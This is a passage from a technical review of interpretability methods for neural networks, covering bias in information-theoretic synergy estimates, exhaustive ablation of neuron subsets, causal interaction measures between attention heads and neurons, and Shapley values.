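*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) recommends checking occupancy, which is the number of distinct patterns divided by the number of samples, and the singleton fraction, which is the share of patterns that occur only once. As occupancy approaches 1, the estimated information about a label approaches the label's full entropy, whether or not the network has learned anything. In BERT's first layer, occupancy must have been 1 or very close to it.

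Standard corrections do not fix an estimate in this state. Suppose 500 samples give 500 distinct patterns and the classes are equally common. With two classes, the plug-in estimate is 1 bit and the formula above subtracts 0.72 bits, leaving 0.28 bits that may be entirely due to bias. With ten classes, the formula subtracts 6.48 bits from an estimate of 3.32 bits, giving a negative result.

### Activations without noise

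Activations in artificial networks usually contain no noise, so an unrounded value can identify the input. This is why the digit networks in the previous section needed rounding. Biological recordings mostly don't have this problem.

If the target is continuous, the information can be infinite. For example, when a later activation exactly copies a neuron's, measuring one to an extra decimal place also determines an extra decimal place of the other. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* cites work by Saxe, Goldfeld and their colleagues, who showed that estimates for such networks depend mainly on the researcher's choice of bins or noise.

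Adding noise makes the information finite, but its value then depends on the amount of noise. If a Gaussian activation has a standard deviation of 1, a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.1 carries 3.3 bits of information about it. Reducing the noise to 0.01 doubles this to 6.6 bits. The result is best understood as the information available to an observer who can read the neuron with a stated precision.

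The number of bins affects how much information is measured. An activation spread evenly over its range shares 3 bits with an exact copy of itself when both are sorted into eight equal bins, and 6 bits with 64. Binning can also change the kind of information measured. Suppose *A* and *B* are independent random bits, neuron 1 has four levels given by 2*A* + *B*, neuron 2 is on when *A* and *B* differ, and the label is *B*. Neuron 1 alone determines the label. But if its activation is sorted into a low half and a high half, the binned value gives only *A*. The label is then the XOR of that value and neuron 2, so one bit of unique information has become one bit of synergy.

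For neurons that output zero on many inputs, one natural choice is to give zero its own bin and split the positive values into bins with equal numbers of samples. The simplest version records only whether the neuron is on or off. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* uses these on-off patterns because the network's own nonlinearity defines them. The patterns leave out how strongly a neuron is active, and those that cover whole layers soon become unique to each input.

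A Gaussian model replaces the table of frequencies with a covariance matrix, which has far fewer numbers to estimate. It cannot represent an XOR pattern, and Lorenz and colleagues found that with discrete stimuli it sometimes indicated synergy or redundancy that was clearly absent. Exact relationships between the sources and the target also remain a problem. Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, had to assume some noise between the two to keep the information finite.

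Nearest-neighbour estimators don't bin the data or assume it is Gaussian. The most common, KSG (after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger), finds the distance from each sample to its *k*th nearest neighbour using both variables together. It then counts how many samples lie within that distance on each variable alone. If it finds few samples beyond the original *k*, the two variables are closely related.

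KSG underestimates mutual information when one variable almost determines the other. Its highest possible estimate grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, and Gorle and Weissman (2026) show in *A Poisson Transition and Bias Law for KSG Mutual-Information Estimation* that the estimate can be far too low even when the true value is below that ceiling. They simulated a nearly noiseless Gaussian relationship with 8,000 samples and a true information of about 9.6 bits, which is 0.86 bits below the ceiling. The estimate was 0.4 bits too low when each variable had one dimension and 2.4 bits too low when each had four. They derived a correction from the share of samples with no extra neighbours, but it assumes a Gaussian relationship and becomes unreliable when such samples are rare.

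KSG may hide real synergy in small groups of neurons that nearly determine a later activation. A group's information about the activation is larger than any single neuron's and involves more dimensions, so KSG may underestimate it more.

### Subtracting the bias

The best remedy is often more data. An artificial network, unlike an animal, can process as many inputs as a researcher can supply, and some tasks have few enough inputs to cover completely. Addition modulo 97, for example, has 9,409 input pairs, so running them all gives exact probabilities and no sampling bias. When running every input is impossible, several corrections can help.

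Randomly shuffling the target labels among the samples removes all real information about them, so any information measured afterwards is bias. Lorenz and colleagues averaged this bias over 20 shuffles and subtracted it from the original estimate. They corrected the joint information, the information from each source alone and the synergy, then calculated the other atoms from the PID equations so that everything still added up.

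The shuffle correction usually subtracts slightly too much from synergy. An informative neuron's responses fall into only some of its bins for each class, so its real table has fewer occupied cells than the shuffled one, and less bias. Synergy that remains positive after the correction is therefore fairly convincing.

**Extrapolation.** The bias shrinks as the sample grows, so a researcher can measure the trend and extend it to an infinite sample. The usual method computes the estimate on all the data, on halves and on quarters, and fits

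$$I_{\text{plug-in}}=I_{\text{true}}+\frac{a}{N}+\frac{b}{N^2}.$$

For the uninformative pair in the table, the formula predicts an estimate of 0.045 bits from 1,000 samples, 0.091 from 500 and 0.182 from 250. Halving the number of samples doubles the estimate, so the fitted true value is zero. The bin edges should stay the same for every sample size, as they did in the simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, or changes in the bins will also affect the trend.

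Extrapolation tends to leave a little bias, whereas shuffling removes too much, so the two results give a rough range for the true synergy. The team prefers a weighted average of the two, with weights fitted to simulations. With 512 samples, this average was accurate for up to six bins per neuron and six target classes, while uncorrected estimates had small errors only with two bins and two classes.

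All three methods worked well in their simulations when

$$N>4SR^2.$$

With eight bins, the rule requires more than 512 samples for two classes and more than 25,600 for 100 classes. If the target is the next token and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the requirement rises to 12.8 million. This is another reason to choose a narrow target, such as whether the verb is plural. The rule applies to corrected estimates, and uncorrected ones need far more data.

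The tests covered BROJA, I_min and MMI. The corrections do not assume a particular definition of redundancy, so they may also work for shared exclusions, but anyone using that measure should first try them on simulated neurons with known atoms. The corrections are heuristic, and Lorenz and colleagues do not guarantee the sign of the remaining error.

Analytic correction, the quickest method, subtracts the bias that the formula predicts. In simulations reported in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026), this centred the estimate for independent variables near zero, with the clearest benefit at 200 samples or fewer. However, the correction depends on the number of possible patterns, which is hard to know. Counting those in the sample gives too low a number, because rare patterns may not have appeared. Ince and colleagues describe a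 Bayesian procedure that estimates how many are missing.

One estimator adds and subtracts terms from shuffled data to cancel most of the bias. In a simulation of eight neurons with 256 possible patterns, the bias of the plug-in estimate became negligible only at about 8,192 samples per stimulus. The shuffled estimator combined with the analytic correction was accurate with about as many samples per stimulus as there were patterns. It works best when the neurons are only weakly correlated for a given stimulus.

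A correction is unnecessary if the only question is whether a neuron or pair carries any information. The researcher can compare the plug-in value with the values from shuffled data, since both contain the same kind of bias. Ince and colleagues note that the uncorrected value gives a more powerful test because corrections add random error.

### O-information from small samples

O-information combines the entropies of sets of different sizes, and the entropy estimated from the largest table again has the most bias. For three independent variables, the first-order error equals the false net synergy calculated earlier, with the opposite sign. In *Bias in O-Information Estimation*, Gehlen, Li and colleagues (2024) simulated independent triplets, whose true O-information is zero. With 50 bins per variable and 10,000 samples, the average estimate was −3.11 bits. The independent variables therefore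 appeared to have more than half the maximum synergy possible with 50 bins (−5.64 bits).

The direction of the bias depends on the system. Perfectly synergistic triplets looked less synergistic than they were, while estimates for triplets of copies had almost no bias once there were more samples than bins. Small samples therefore make independent and synergistic groups harder to tell apart.

Gehlen and colleagues adapted the analytic correction to O-information, but it removed only part of the bias. For independent triplets with ten bins and 1,684 samples, it moved the average from −0.377 to −0.142 bits. Nearly a fifth of the 1,000 possible combinations never appear in a sample of that size, so a correction based on observed combinations is too small. They therefore recommend comparing results with simulated independent variables that have the same number of samples and bins. When the bins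 are equally full, the same simulation can be used for every triplet in the data set, which takes much less computation than shuffling each one separately.

Using fewer bins reduces the bias but does not always make small samples adequate. *Cross-order induced behaviors in contagion dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) reports that it took about 10,000 samples for clear patterns to appear among just three binary variables. The formula gives a bias of less than 0.0001 bits in that case, so random scatter was probably the main obstacle.

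### Correcting a Gaussian decomposition

For Gaussian variables, an exact formula gives the bias of each mutual information from the number of samples and dimensions alone. It does not show how to divide the bias among the PID atoms. Venkatesh and colleagues proposed the first method for doing so. They worked with the union information, which is everything except synergy, and assumed that bias makes up the same fraction of it as of the joint information:

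$$I_{\cup}^{\text{corrected}}=I_{\cup}\left(1-\frac{\text{bias of joint information}}{\text{estimated joint information}}\right).$$

They called the method heuristic, and it worked reasonably well in their own examples. Lorenz and colleagues later found that the assumption is often wrong, because union information has much less bias than joint information.

Suppose the true joint information is 2 bits, made up of 1.5 bits of union information and 0.5 bits of synergy. Sampling bias raises the joint estimate by 1 bit, to 3 bits, but raises the union estimate by only 0.2 bits, to 1.7 bits. The method reduces both estimates by a third, which corrects the joint information to 2 bits but lowers the union information to 1.13 bits. The synergy estimate is then 0.87 bits instead of 0.5. Redundancy is also too high, because it equals the sum of the two single informations minus the union information.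 In simulations by Lorenz and colleagues, the remaining error reached 30–40% of the true joint information and persisted in large samples.

Their replacement first fits a Gaussian model to the data. They draw new samples of the same size from the model, run the decomposition on each, and compare the average with the model's exact values. The difference estimates the bias, and they average it with the estimate from shuffled targets. This worked well when the number of samples exceeded 12 times the number of dimensions in each source and the target. Extrapolation is unsuitable here because Gaussian bias does not follow the polynomial above.

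For two single neurons and a one-dimensional target, the bias of a Gaussian estimate is usually negligible, and a wrong Gaussian model is the larger risk. The correction matters when each source is a group of neurons. In brain-imaging data with 20 dimensions per source and 256 samples, the bias was about 35% of the corrected synergy and 10% of the corrected redundancy. *A scalable estimator of higher-order information in complex dynamical systems* (2025) found that correcting the bias in a related measure, W-information, made its estimates converge much faster as the sample grew.

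### Comparing groups with different total information

Even perfectly estimated atoms can be misleading when two groups differ in total information. In the earlier example, where a later activation is the sum of two independent Gaussian neurons and noise, changing only the noise changes the fraction of the total information that is synergy under MMI.

| Noise as a share of the target's variance | Joint information (bits) | Synergy (bits) | Synergy as a share of the total |
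|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.09 | 53% |
| 20% | 1.16 | 0.79 | 68% |
| 2% | 2.82 | 2.34 | 83% |

The neurons combine in the same way in all three rows. Someone comparing an early training checkpoint with a later, less noisy one could therefore report a shift towards synergy when only the noise had changed. Dividing by the total information does not prevent this.

In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues compare each system with many random systems that have the same total information. They report the percentile of each information atom, such as redundancy or synergy, relative to its values in the random systems. When they varied the noise up to a hundredfold in Gaussian simulations, these percentiles stayed nearly constant, while each atom's share of the total information changed.

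They applied the method to brain recordings from people who had taken LSD, ketamine or psilocybin. All the raw atoms were lower than with a placebo because the total information was lower. They also used I_dep, one of the PID measures described earlier. Under this measure, dividing the atoms by the total information gave inconsistent results across the drugs, but the percentiles showed relatively more synergy with all three.

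The percentile depends on which random systems the researcher generates, and it is unstable when an atom is close to zero. It also does not correct sampling bias, so the researcher has to correct the bias first. Otherwise, spurious information raises the total that the random systems must match.

### A routine for reporting estimates

To judge an estimate of synergy, a reader needs enough detail to see how much of it could be bias. The following steps suit a small group of neurons and a discrete target.

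1. State the number of independent samples. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so 100,000 tokens from 500 documents are worth fewer than 100,000 samples. Shuffling should then exchange labels between documents.
2. State the number of bins, how the edges were set, and the number of target classes. Compare the sample size with 4*SR*² for a pair, and give the occupancy and singleton fraction for the whole group.
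3. Give the plug-in value, the average from shuffled targets, and the corrected value from at least two methods. If shuffling and extrapolation disagree about whether there is any synergy, the sample is too small.
4. Repeat the analysis on half the data and with a different number of bins. Lorenz and colleagues found that their corrected results barely changed on half the data, while the uncorrected ones did.
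5. Include a case where the true answer is zero. They used brain activity from before the stimulus appeared. In a language model that reads from left to right, a researcher can use activations from before the relevant word, provided the earlier text does not help to predict it.
6. After a search through many pairs, measure the best ones again on new inputs. Corrections remove the average error but not the luck of the winner. Among 10,000 unrelated pairs with eight bins, two classes and 1,000 samples, the highest net synergy would typically still be about 0.03 bits after correction.
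7. When comparing layers, models or training checkpoints, report the total information alongside the atoms, and use a null model if the totals differ.

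## Measuring joint causal effect by ablating every subset

The information measures need only recordings, but measuring what a group of neurons does together requires switching its members off in combination. In a small group, a researcher can test every combination, which gives a complete record of the group's joint effect on the model's output for a given prompt. This record can reveal backups and dependencies that single ablations miss.

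### The table of coalitions

For a group of *n* neurons, the procedure has three steps:

1. Fix the prompt, the replacement for ablated activations, and the output to record, preferably a logit difference.
2. Run the network once for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of the group. In each run, leave that subset (the coalition) intact and ablate the rest of the group.
3. Record the output *v*(*S*) for each coalition *S*. These numbers form the value function.

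Six neurons need 64 runs per prompt, and 12 need 4,096.

The researcher also has to decide whether to ablate neurons outside the group. Yavuz left them intact, whereas Shilov and colleagues ablated almost all the other neurons in the same layers. Leaving them intact tests the group in a working network, but backup neurons outside the group may hide its effect. Ablating them removes those backups, but the group is then tested in a network that is already damaged.

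Suppose neurons A and B supply the same signal, so either one is enough. Neuron C amplifies the signal but does nothing without it. The signal adds 1 to the logit difference when C is ablated and 3 when C is intact.

| Set | Output with only this set intact | Dividend | Damage from removing this set | Interaction computed from damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
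| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | – |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| A, B | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B, C | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | 3 | −2 | 3 | −2 |

### Dividends

A coalition's dividend is the part of its output that no smaller coalition inside it accounts for:

$$w(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

For A and C, the dividend is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2, the amount that C adds by amplifying A's signal. The dividend of all three neurons is −2 because the dividends of AC and BC both count the amplification, which happens only once.

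*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021) proves that the dividends add up to the output of the full group, which is 3 here. The players in that work are parts of the input, but the proof holds for neurons too. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) lists further properties. If an output rises only when every member of a set is present, only that set has a non-zero dividend. Dividends are also linear, so computing them from a table averaged over prompts gives the same result as averaging each prompt's dividends. The average can still mislead, since a pair that acts as OR on half the prompts and AND on the other half may have an average dividend of zero.

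Dividends of larger groups are more sensitive to measurement error. A pair's dividend combines four runs, and the dividend of *k* neurons combines 2ᵏ. If every run has an independent error of the same typical size, the typical error in the dividend is 2^(*k*/2) times that of one run. This is twice as large for a pair and 64 times as large for a group of 12. The table for 12 neurons is therefore much better evidence about pairs than about the dividend of all 12.

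### Why the sign depends on adding or removing

Many studies start from the intact network and measure damage. If *N* is the whole group, the damage from removing a set *M* is

$$d(M)=v(N)-v(N\setminus M),$$

and the interaction of a pair is the joint damage minus the two single damages:

$$J(A,B)=d(A,B)-d(A)-d(B).$$

When the group contains only A and B, substituting the first formula into the second gives

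$$J(A,B)=-\left[v(A,B)-v(A)-v(B)+v(\varnothing)\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the pair's dividend, so the two measures have the same size but opposite signs. If two neurons back each other up, adding the second to the first gains nothing, so the effect of adding both is less than additive. Removing only one changes nothing, but removing both eliminates the pair's whole contribution, so the effect of removing both is more than additive. In an AND pattern, both signs reverse.

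In a larger group, the two calculations also differ in what the other neurons are doing. A pair's dividend compares runs in which the rest of the group is ablated, while *J* compares runs in which it is intact. The general relation is

$$J(M)=(-1)^{|M|+1}\sum_{S\supseteq M}w(S),$$

where the sum covers *M* and every larger set that contains it. The sign reverses for pairs and other even-sized sets but not for triples. In the example, *J*(A,C) = −(2 − 2) = 0. Removing neurons from the intact group shows no interaction between A and C, because B supplies the signal when A is gone. The dividend of 2 shows that C does depend on A when B is absent. A study that ablates only singles and pairs would miss this.

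Names for these interactions also vary. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) concerns a network trained on gene activity in cells. It describes earlier work by Kendiukhov in which removing two related features had a less-than-additive effect in all 20 pairs, and it interprets this as redundancy. Tests of all seven ablation combinations for eight triplets showed the same pattern more strongly. (These features are not neurons; they came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into more interpretable parts.) "Redundancy" is a reasonable word for overlapping effects, but if the features were backups for each other, removing both would do more damage than the sum of removing each alone. Less-than-additive damage suggests that the features depend on each other, or that one ablation already does most of the possible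 damage.

### Minimal sets and the additive fit

A table of coalitions also shows which neurons are enough to preserve an output and which removals are enough to reduce it. A set is minimal if no smaller set inside it has the same effect. In the example, the minimal coalitions that preserve the full output of 3 are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the minimal removals that reduce it are {C} and {A, B}. Yavuz first checked minimality by taking out one neuron at a time, then corrected the check to cover every smaller subset, because adding a neuron to an ablated set can reverse the set's effect.

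A set of neurons may be called "sufficient" because keeping only that set preserves the output, or because removing it destroys the output. Two separate sets are backups for each other if each preserves the output on its own, but not if removing either one destroys the output, because if one could replace the other, removing only one would do little harm.

The additive fit is a quick summary of the whole table. It predicts the damage from removing each subset by adding up the damage from removing each member alone, then multiplying the sum by one slope shared by all subsets of the group. A slope of 1 and an *R*² of 1 mean that the effects add. In the example, the fit explains only 19% of the variance, mostly because it predicts no damage from removing A and B together.

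### Six neurons that can replace one another

Shilov and colleagues ablated all 64 subsets of the six neurons that make Llama-3.1-8B follow "an" with a vowel. Each neuron is in a different layer, so the layer number identifies it. The strongest is L14:11888, neuron 11,888 in layer 14. For each subset, they measured the KL divergence from the intact model's prediction, averaged over 100 prompts. In every run, they also ablated the other neurons in those six layers, except the four always-on ones.

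| Community neurons ablated | Community neurons intact | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | All six | 0.06 |
| Any one | The other five | 0.06–0.07 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846 | The other four | 0.65 |
| L14:11888, L5:3846, L12:14182 | The other three | 2.20 |
| The other four | L14:11888, L5:3846 | 0.07 |
| The other four | L5:3846, L12:14182 | About 0.2 |
| The other five | L14:11888 | 0.68 |
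| All six | None | 4.56 |

Removing the layer-14 and layer-5 neurons together raises the divergence by 0.59, but removing either one alone raises it by at most 0.01. The pair interaction is therefore at least 0.57, and its positive sign indicates that the neurons act as backups for each other.

Running the same two tests in reverse gives an interaction of the opposite sign. With all six neurons ablated, restoring the layer-14 neuron lowers the divergence by 3.88, and restoring the layer-5 and layer-12 neurons instead lowers it by about 4.4. If these effects were additive, restoring all three would lower the divergence by more than 8, but it starts at 4.56 and cannot fall below zero.

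The layer-14 neuron has the largest effect of the six when it acts alone, but removing it from the full community has little effect. Ranking the neurons by single ablations in this setup would therefore place it among the unimportant ones. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting, in which members contribute unequal amounts towards the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

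Some of the excess damage comes from measuring it with KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of small changes in the logits. As a rough check, suppose each removal shifted the logits by the same amount in the same direction and produced a divergence of 0.07 alone. Two removals would produce about 0.28, three about 0.63 and six about 2.5. The measured values of 0.65, 2.20 and 4.56 are all higher, so this quadratic growth alone probably does not explain the pattern. A table of logit differences would be stronger evidence.

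The prompts also came from those on which the community had already passed the tests for necessity and sufficiency. This selection guarantees that divergence is low with all six neurons intact and high with all six ablated. The finding that divergence stays low when any one neuron is ablated is more informative, because the selection doesn't guarantee it.

A seven-neuron community that helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, such as the filename "Delta.exe", is not redundant. Ablating just one of its neurons, L23:6134, raises the mean divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. This increase could mean that the neuron does the copying by itself or that the other six depend on it. The run that ablates the other six and leaves L23:6134 intact can distinguish the two cases. If the divergence stays low, the other six are unnecessary, and if it is high, L23:6134 depends on at least one of them.

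### Twelve neurons and two-step questions

Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each 12-neuron group in three small language models, using questions that require two facts. One question was "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The model has to identify the main character, Simba, before it can answer "Scar". For each subset, Yavuz patched the neurons with their activations from a question that asks only for the main character, then measured the logit of "Scar" minus the logit of "Simba". Yavuz counted the answer as changed when this difference fell below zero.

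| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer changes with all 12 patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Size of the smallest subset that changes the answer | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions where two separate subsets each change it | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| *R*² of the additive fit | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope of the additive fit | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Interacting pairs | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

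Patching 12 random neurons from the same layers never changed an answer, but patching a few of the selected neurons was usually enough to change it. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

The slopes near 0.8 mean that ablating a subset had about a fifth less effect than the sum of its members' single effects. This is consistent with the small number of interacting pairs, because many tiny interactions can add up. Suppose ablating each of 12 neurons alone lowers the margin by 0.8 logits, and ablating any two together lowers it by 0.06 less than the sum of their single effects. A subset of six neurons contains 15 pairs, so ablating it lowers the margin by 4.8 − 0.9 = 3.9 logits. The slope over all subsets would be 0.78, even though no single interaction is large.

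Yavuz's method could not have detected interactions that small. The models ran in bfloat16, a number format that stores values between 16 and 32 in steps of 0.125. Yavuz remeasured 30 subsets per question with a different batch size, and the largest differences ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits across the models. To count as interacting, a pair had to deviate from additivity by at least three times this noise floor and at least 5% of the full group's effect. The threshold was therefore never below 0.375 logits and could be 1.5 or more. The counts in the table show that large pair interactions are rare in these groups, but they are weak evidence against small ones.

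Separate subsets that each change the answer don't show that the neurons are backups, because simple addition can produce such subsets too. If ablating each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.8 logits, any four are enough to overcome a margin of 3, and the group contains three separate sets of four. With a margin of 5, it takes seven neurons, and a group of 12 can't contain two separate sets of seven.

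The results fit this explanation. Among the questions where patching the full group changed the answer, separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 with an original margin below 4, but only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing the results for Qwen and describes the finding as exploratory.

An exhaustive table is also specific to the question it was measured on. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the ranking of subsets by effect stayed almost the same, with a typical correlation of 0.97 or 0.98. But applying the corresponding patch to the same neurons on a different question typically lowered the margin by only 9–18%, compared with more than 150% on the original question.

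### The interaction inside a single patch

Even patching one component involves an interaction, because the rest of the network also responds to the prompt. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse this interaction by treating the component as one player and everything that bypasses it as the other. In a transformer, a bypass always exists because the residual stream carries earlier information past every component.

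Four runs are enough to measure the interaction:

- *Y*₁₁ is the output on the original prompt.
- *Y*₀₀ is the output on the corrupted prompt.
- *Y*₁₀ is the output on the corrupted prompt with the component's original activation patched in (denoising).
- *Y*₀₁ is the output on the original prompt with the component's corrupted activation patched in (noising).

The effect of denoising is the pure indirect effect (PIE), and the effect of noising is the natural indirect effect (NIE):

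$$\begin{aligned}
\text{PIE}&=Y_{10}-Y_{00}\\
\text{NIE}&=Y_{11}-Y_{01}\\
\text{INT}&=\text{NIE}-\text{PIE}=Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the dividend of a two-player game. Noising therefore measures the component's own effect plus its interaction with the bypass. A negative interaction means the rest of the network can partly replace the component, and a positive one means the component depends on the rest.

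Vaidyanathan and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's activations on the two prompts, and δ_B the corresponding difference in the bypass. Let Ψ(*z*) be the output as a function of the running total *z*. Then

$$|\text{INT}|\le\|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max_z\|\nabla^2\Psi(z)\|.$$

The last factor measures curvature, or how quickly the slope of the output changes, over the region between the four runs. If the later layers are linear in that region, the curvature and the interaction are both zero. The interaction is also small when the two prompts produce similar activations.

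The choice of prompts therefore affects how well noising and denoising agree. In GPT-2 small, their rankings of attention heads had a correlation of 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task where the two prompts differed in one word. On the two-names task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names, but 0.509 when it used three unrelated names. With unrelated names, the correlation was only 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium.

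Tracr converts simple programs into transformers, which researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. In 99 of 129 such programs, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input pair, so a method that works on these transformers may still fail on a trained model.

The table covers five heads from the two-names task. Each value is the change in the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one, averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs with unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9.

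| Head | Role | Denoising (PIE) | Interaction (INT) | Noising (NIE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L5H5 | Detects repetition | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| L8H6 | Directs attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the correct name's logit | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |

L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads, but its effect under noising is almost 90% smaller because the rest of the network compensates. L9H6 ranks second under denoising and 142nd under noising. L8H6 ranks 133rd under denoising and first under noising. Restoring it to the corrupted run has almost no effect because the later heads it works through lack the information they need. Neither ranking is complete, so it is useful to compute both before choosing a group.

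### Backups, chains and harmful heads

Because the interaction with the bypass does not show which other components are involved, Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched pairs and groups of heads, using noising. They prove that the damage from patching a set equals the sum of the single effects plus an interaction term for every subset of two or more heads. These terms are the values *J* defined above, so their signs follow the damage convention. A head with a backup therefore has a negative interaction with its bypass but a positive pair interaction with the backup.

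Chains of heads produced negative pair interactions. In the two-names task, early heads detect the repeated name, and four later heads, including L8H6, use that information to steer the name movers away from that name. All 36 pairings of an early head with one of these four had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503. Removing a head does less damage when another head in its chain is already gone, as in an AND pattern.

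Backups produced positive interactions. Head L10H2 had an effect of 0.05 in the intact model and 0.31 after the three name movers were ablated, an interaction of 0.26. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three other documented backups that behave like name movers, had interactions with the name movers of 0.02 or less in size. All three have negative interactions with their bypass, so a researcher with only those scores might have expected larger ones. The interactions of the eight documented backups with the name movers total 1.06, and two heads account for about 80% of this. One of them, L11H2, harms task performance in the intact model but improves it once the name movers are ablated.

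A positive interaction can also occur without a backup if one of the heads is harmful. L10H7 lowers the correct name's logit, and it relies on L8H6 to do so. Its effect on the logit difference is −1.25 in the intact model and −0.62 without L8H6, which gives an interaction of 0.63. The interaction is positive because removing L8H6 makes L10H7 less harmful. Researchers should therefore report single effects alongside interactions.

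Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* that any signed pair score mixes unique, redundant and synergistic effects. Their method estimates the three effects separately by masking parts of the system, and it distinguished redundant from synergistic heads in the same GPT-2 circuit.

### Interactions between whole sets

Removing whole sets can make backups easier to see. Gong and colleagues used zero ablation to compare the damage from removing the name movers and their documented backups together with the sum of the damages from removing each one alone.

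| Heads ablated | Sum of single damages | Joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all 11 heads does almost twice as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, while the damage from removing random sets of the same size is roughly additive. Within each of the two sets, the damage is slightly less than additive. The excess therefore comes from interactions between the sets, which amount to 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72.

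Gong and colleagues also prove a result that explains why comparing a head's effect before and after removing a set is so informative. If *S* is the removed set and *u* is another head, then

$$d(u\mid S)-d(u)=\sum_{\varnothing\neq R\subseteq S}J(R\cup\{u\}),$$

where *d*(*u*|*S*) is the additional damage from removing *u* after *S*. For three name movers, the right side contains seven interactions: three pairs, three triples and one set of four. The left side gives their total without measuring each one. Positive and negative terms can cancel, however, so a total of zero does not prove that there are no interactions.

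Removing more components can do less damage. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads in the known circuit for the two-names task, the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they ablated all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Ablating the circuit alone caused the larger drop on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but they shift it towards the wrong name when the circuit is ablated.

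The "an" community shows a similar pattern at the level of neurons. On random prompts ending in "an", ablating its six neurons alone gave a median divergence of 4.99. When Shilov and colleagues ablated nearly all the neurons in those six layers, including the same six, the median was only 3.15. The other neurons therefore make the prediction worse on a typical prompt once the community is missing, so the damage from removing a group does not measure how much the group contributes by itself.

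Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both chains and overlap among entire layers of neurons in GPT-2 small. Each prompt gave the year an event began, and the model had to predict the last two digits of the year it ended, which should be higher than those of the starting year. Ablating the second neuron layer lowered the model's preference for valid years by 0.374 logits, and ablating the third lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, so their interaction accounted for 0.216 of the drop. The first neuron layer had negative interactions with each of the next three, between −0.29 and −0.39, as expected if the later layers use its output.

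Ahmad and colleagues provide the same kind of evidence for single neurons. In Mistral-7B, they patched two neurons that were important for judging whether statements were true. Some later neurons that had opposed the model's judgment or had no effect on it then supported it.

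## Summarising subset effects with Shapley values and interaction indices

A full table of coalitions for 12 neurons contains 4,096 outputs per prompt. To make it readable, researchers condense it into one number per neuron, usually the Shapley value, or one number per pair, called an interaction index. Both summaries average an effect over many coalitions, so they can hide effects that change from one coalition to the next.

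### The Shapley value

The calculation starts with the whole group ablated and restores the neurons one at a time in a random order. A neuron's marginal contribution is the change in output at its turn, and the neurons already intact at that point are its context. The Shapley value is the average marginal contribution over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

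The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the neurons in *S* come before neuron *i*.

In the previous section's example, neurons A and B supply the same signal and C amplifies it. C contributes 0 when it is added first and 2 when it is added later, so its Shapley value is 4/3. A contributes 1 when it is added first, 3 when only C is in place, and 0 once B is in place. Its Shapley value, the average over the six orders, is 5/6, and so is B's. The three values add up to 3, the output of the full group.

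The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The values add up to the difference between the output with the whole group intact and the output with all of it ablated (efficiency).
- Two neurons that make the same contribution in every context get equal values (symmetry).
- A neuron that never changes the output gets zero.
- If a value function is the sum of two others, such as the numbers of correct answers on two sets of images, the Shapley values also add up (additivity).

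Dividends give a shorter formula, which Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove alongside similar ones for interaction indices. Each coalition's dividend is split equally among its members:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{w(S)}{|S|}.$$

For C, this gives 2/2 + 2/2 − 2/3 = 4/3, as before.

### Why AND and OR look the same
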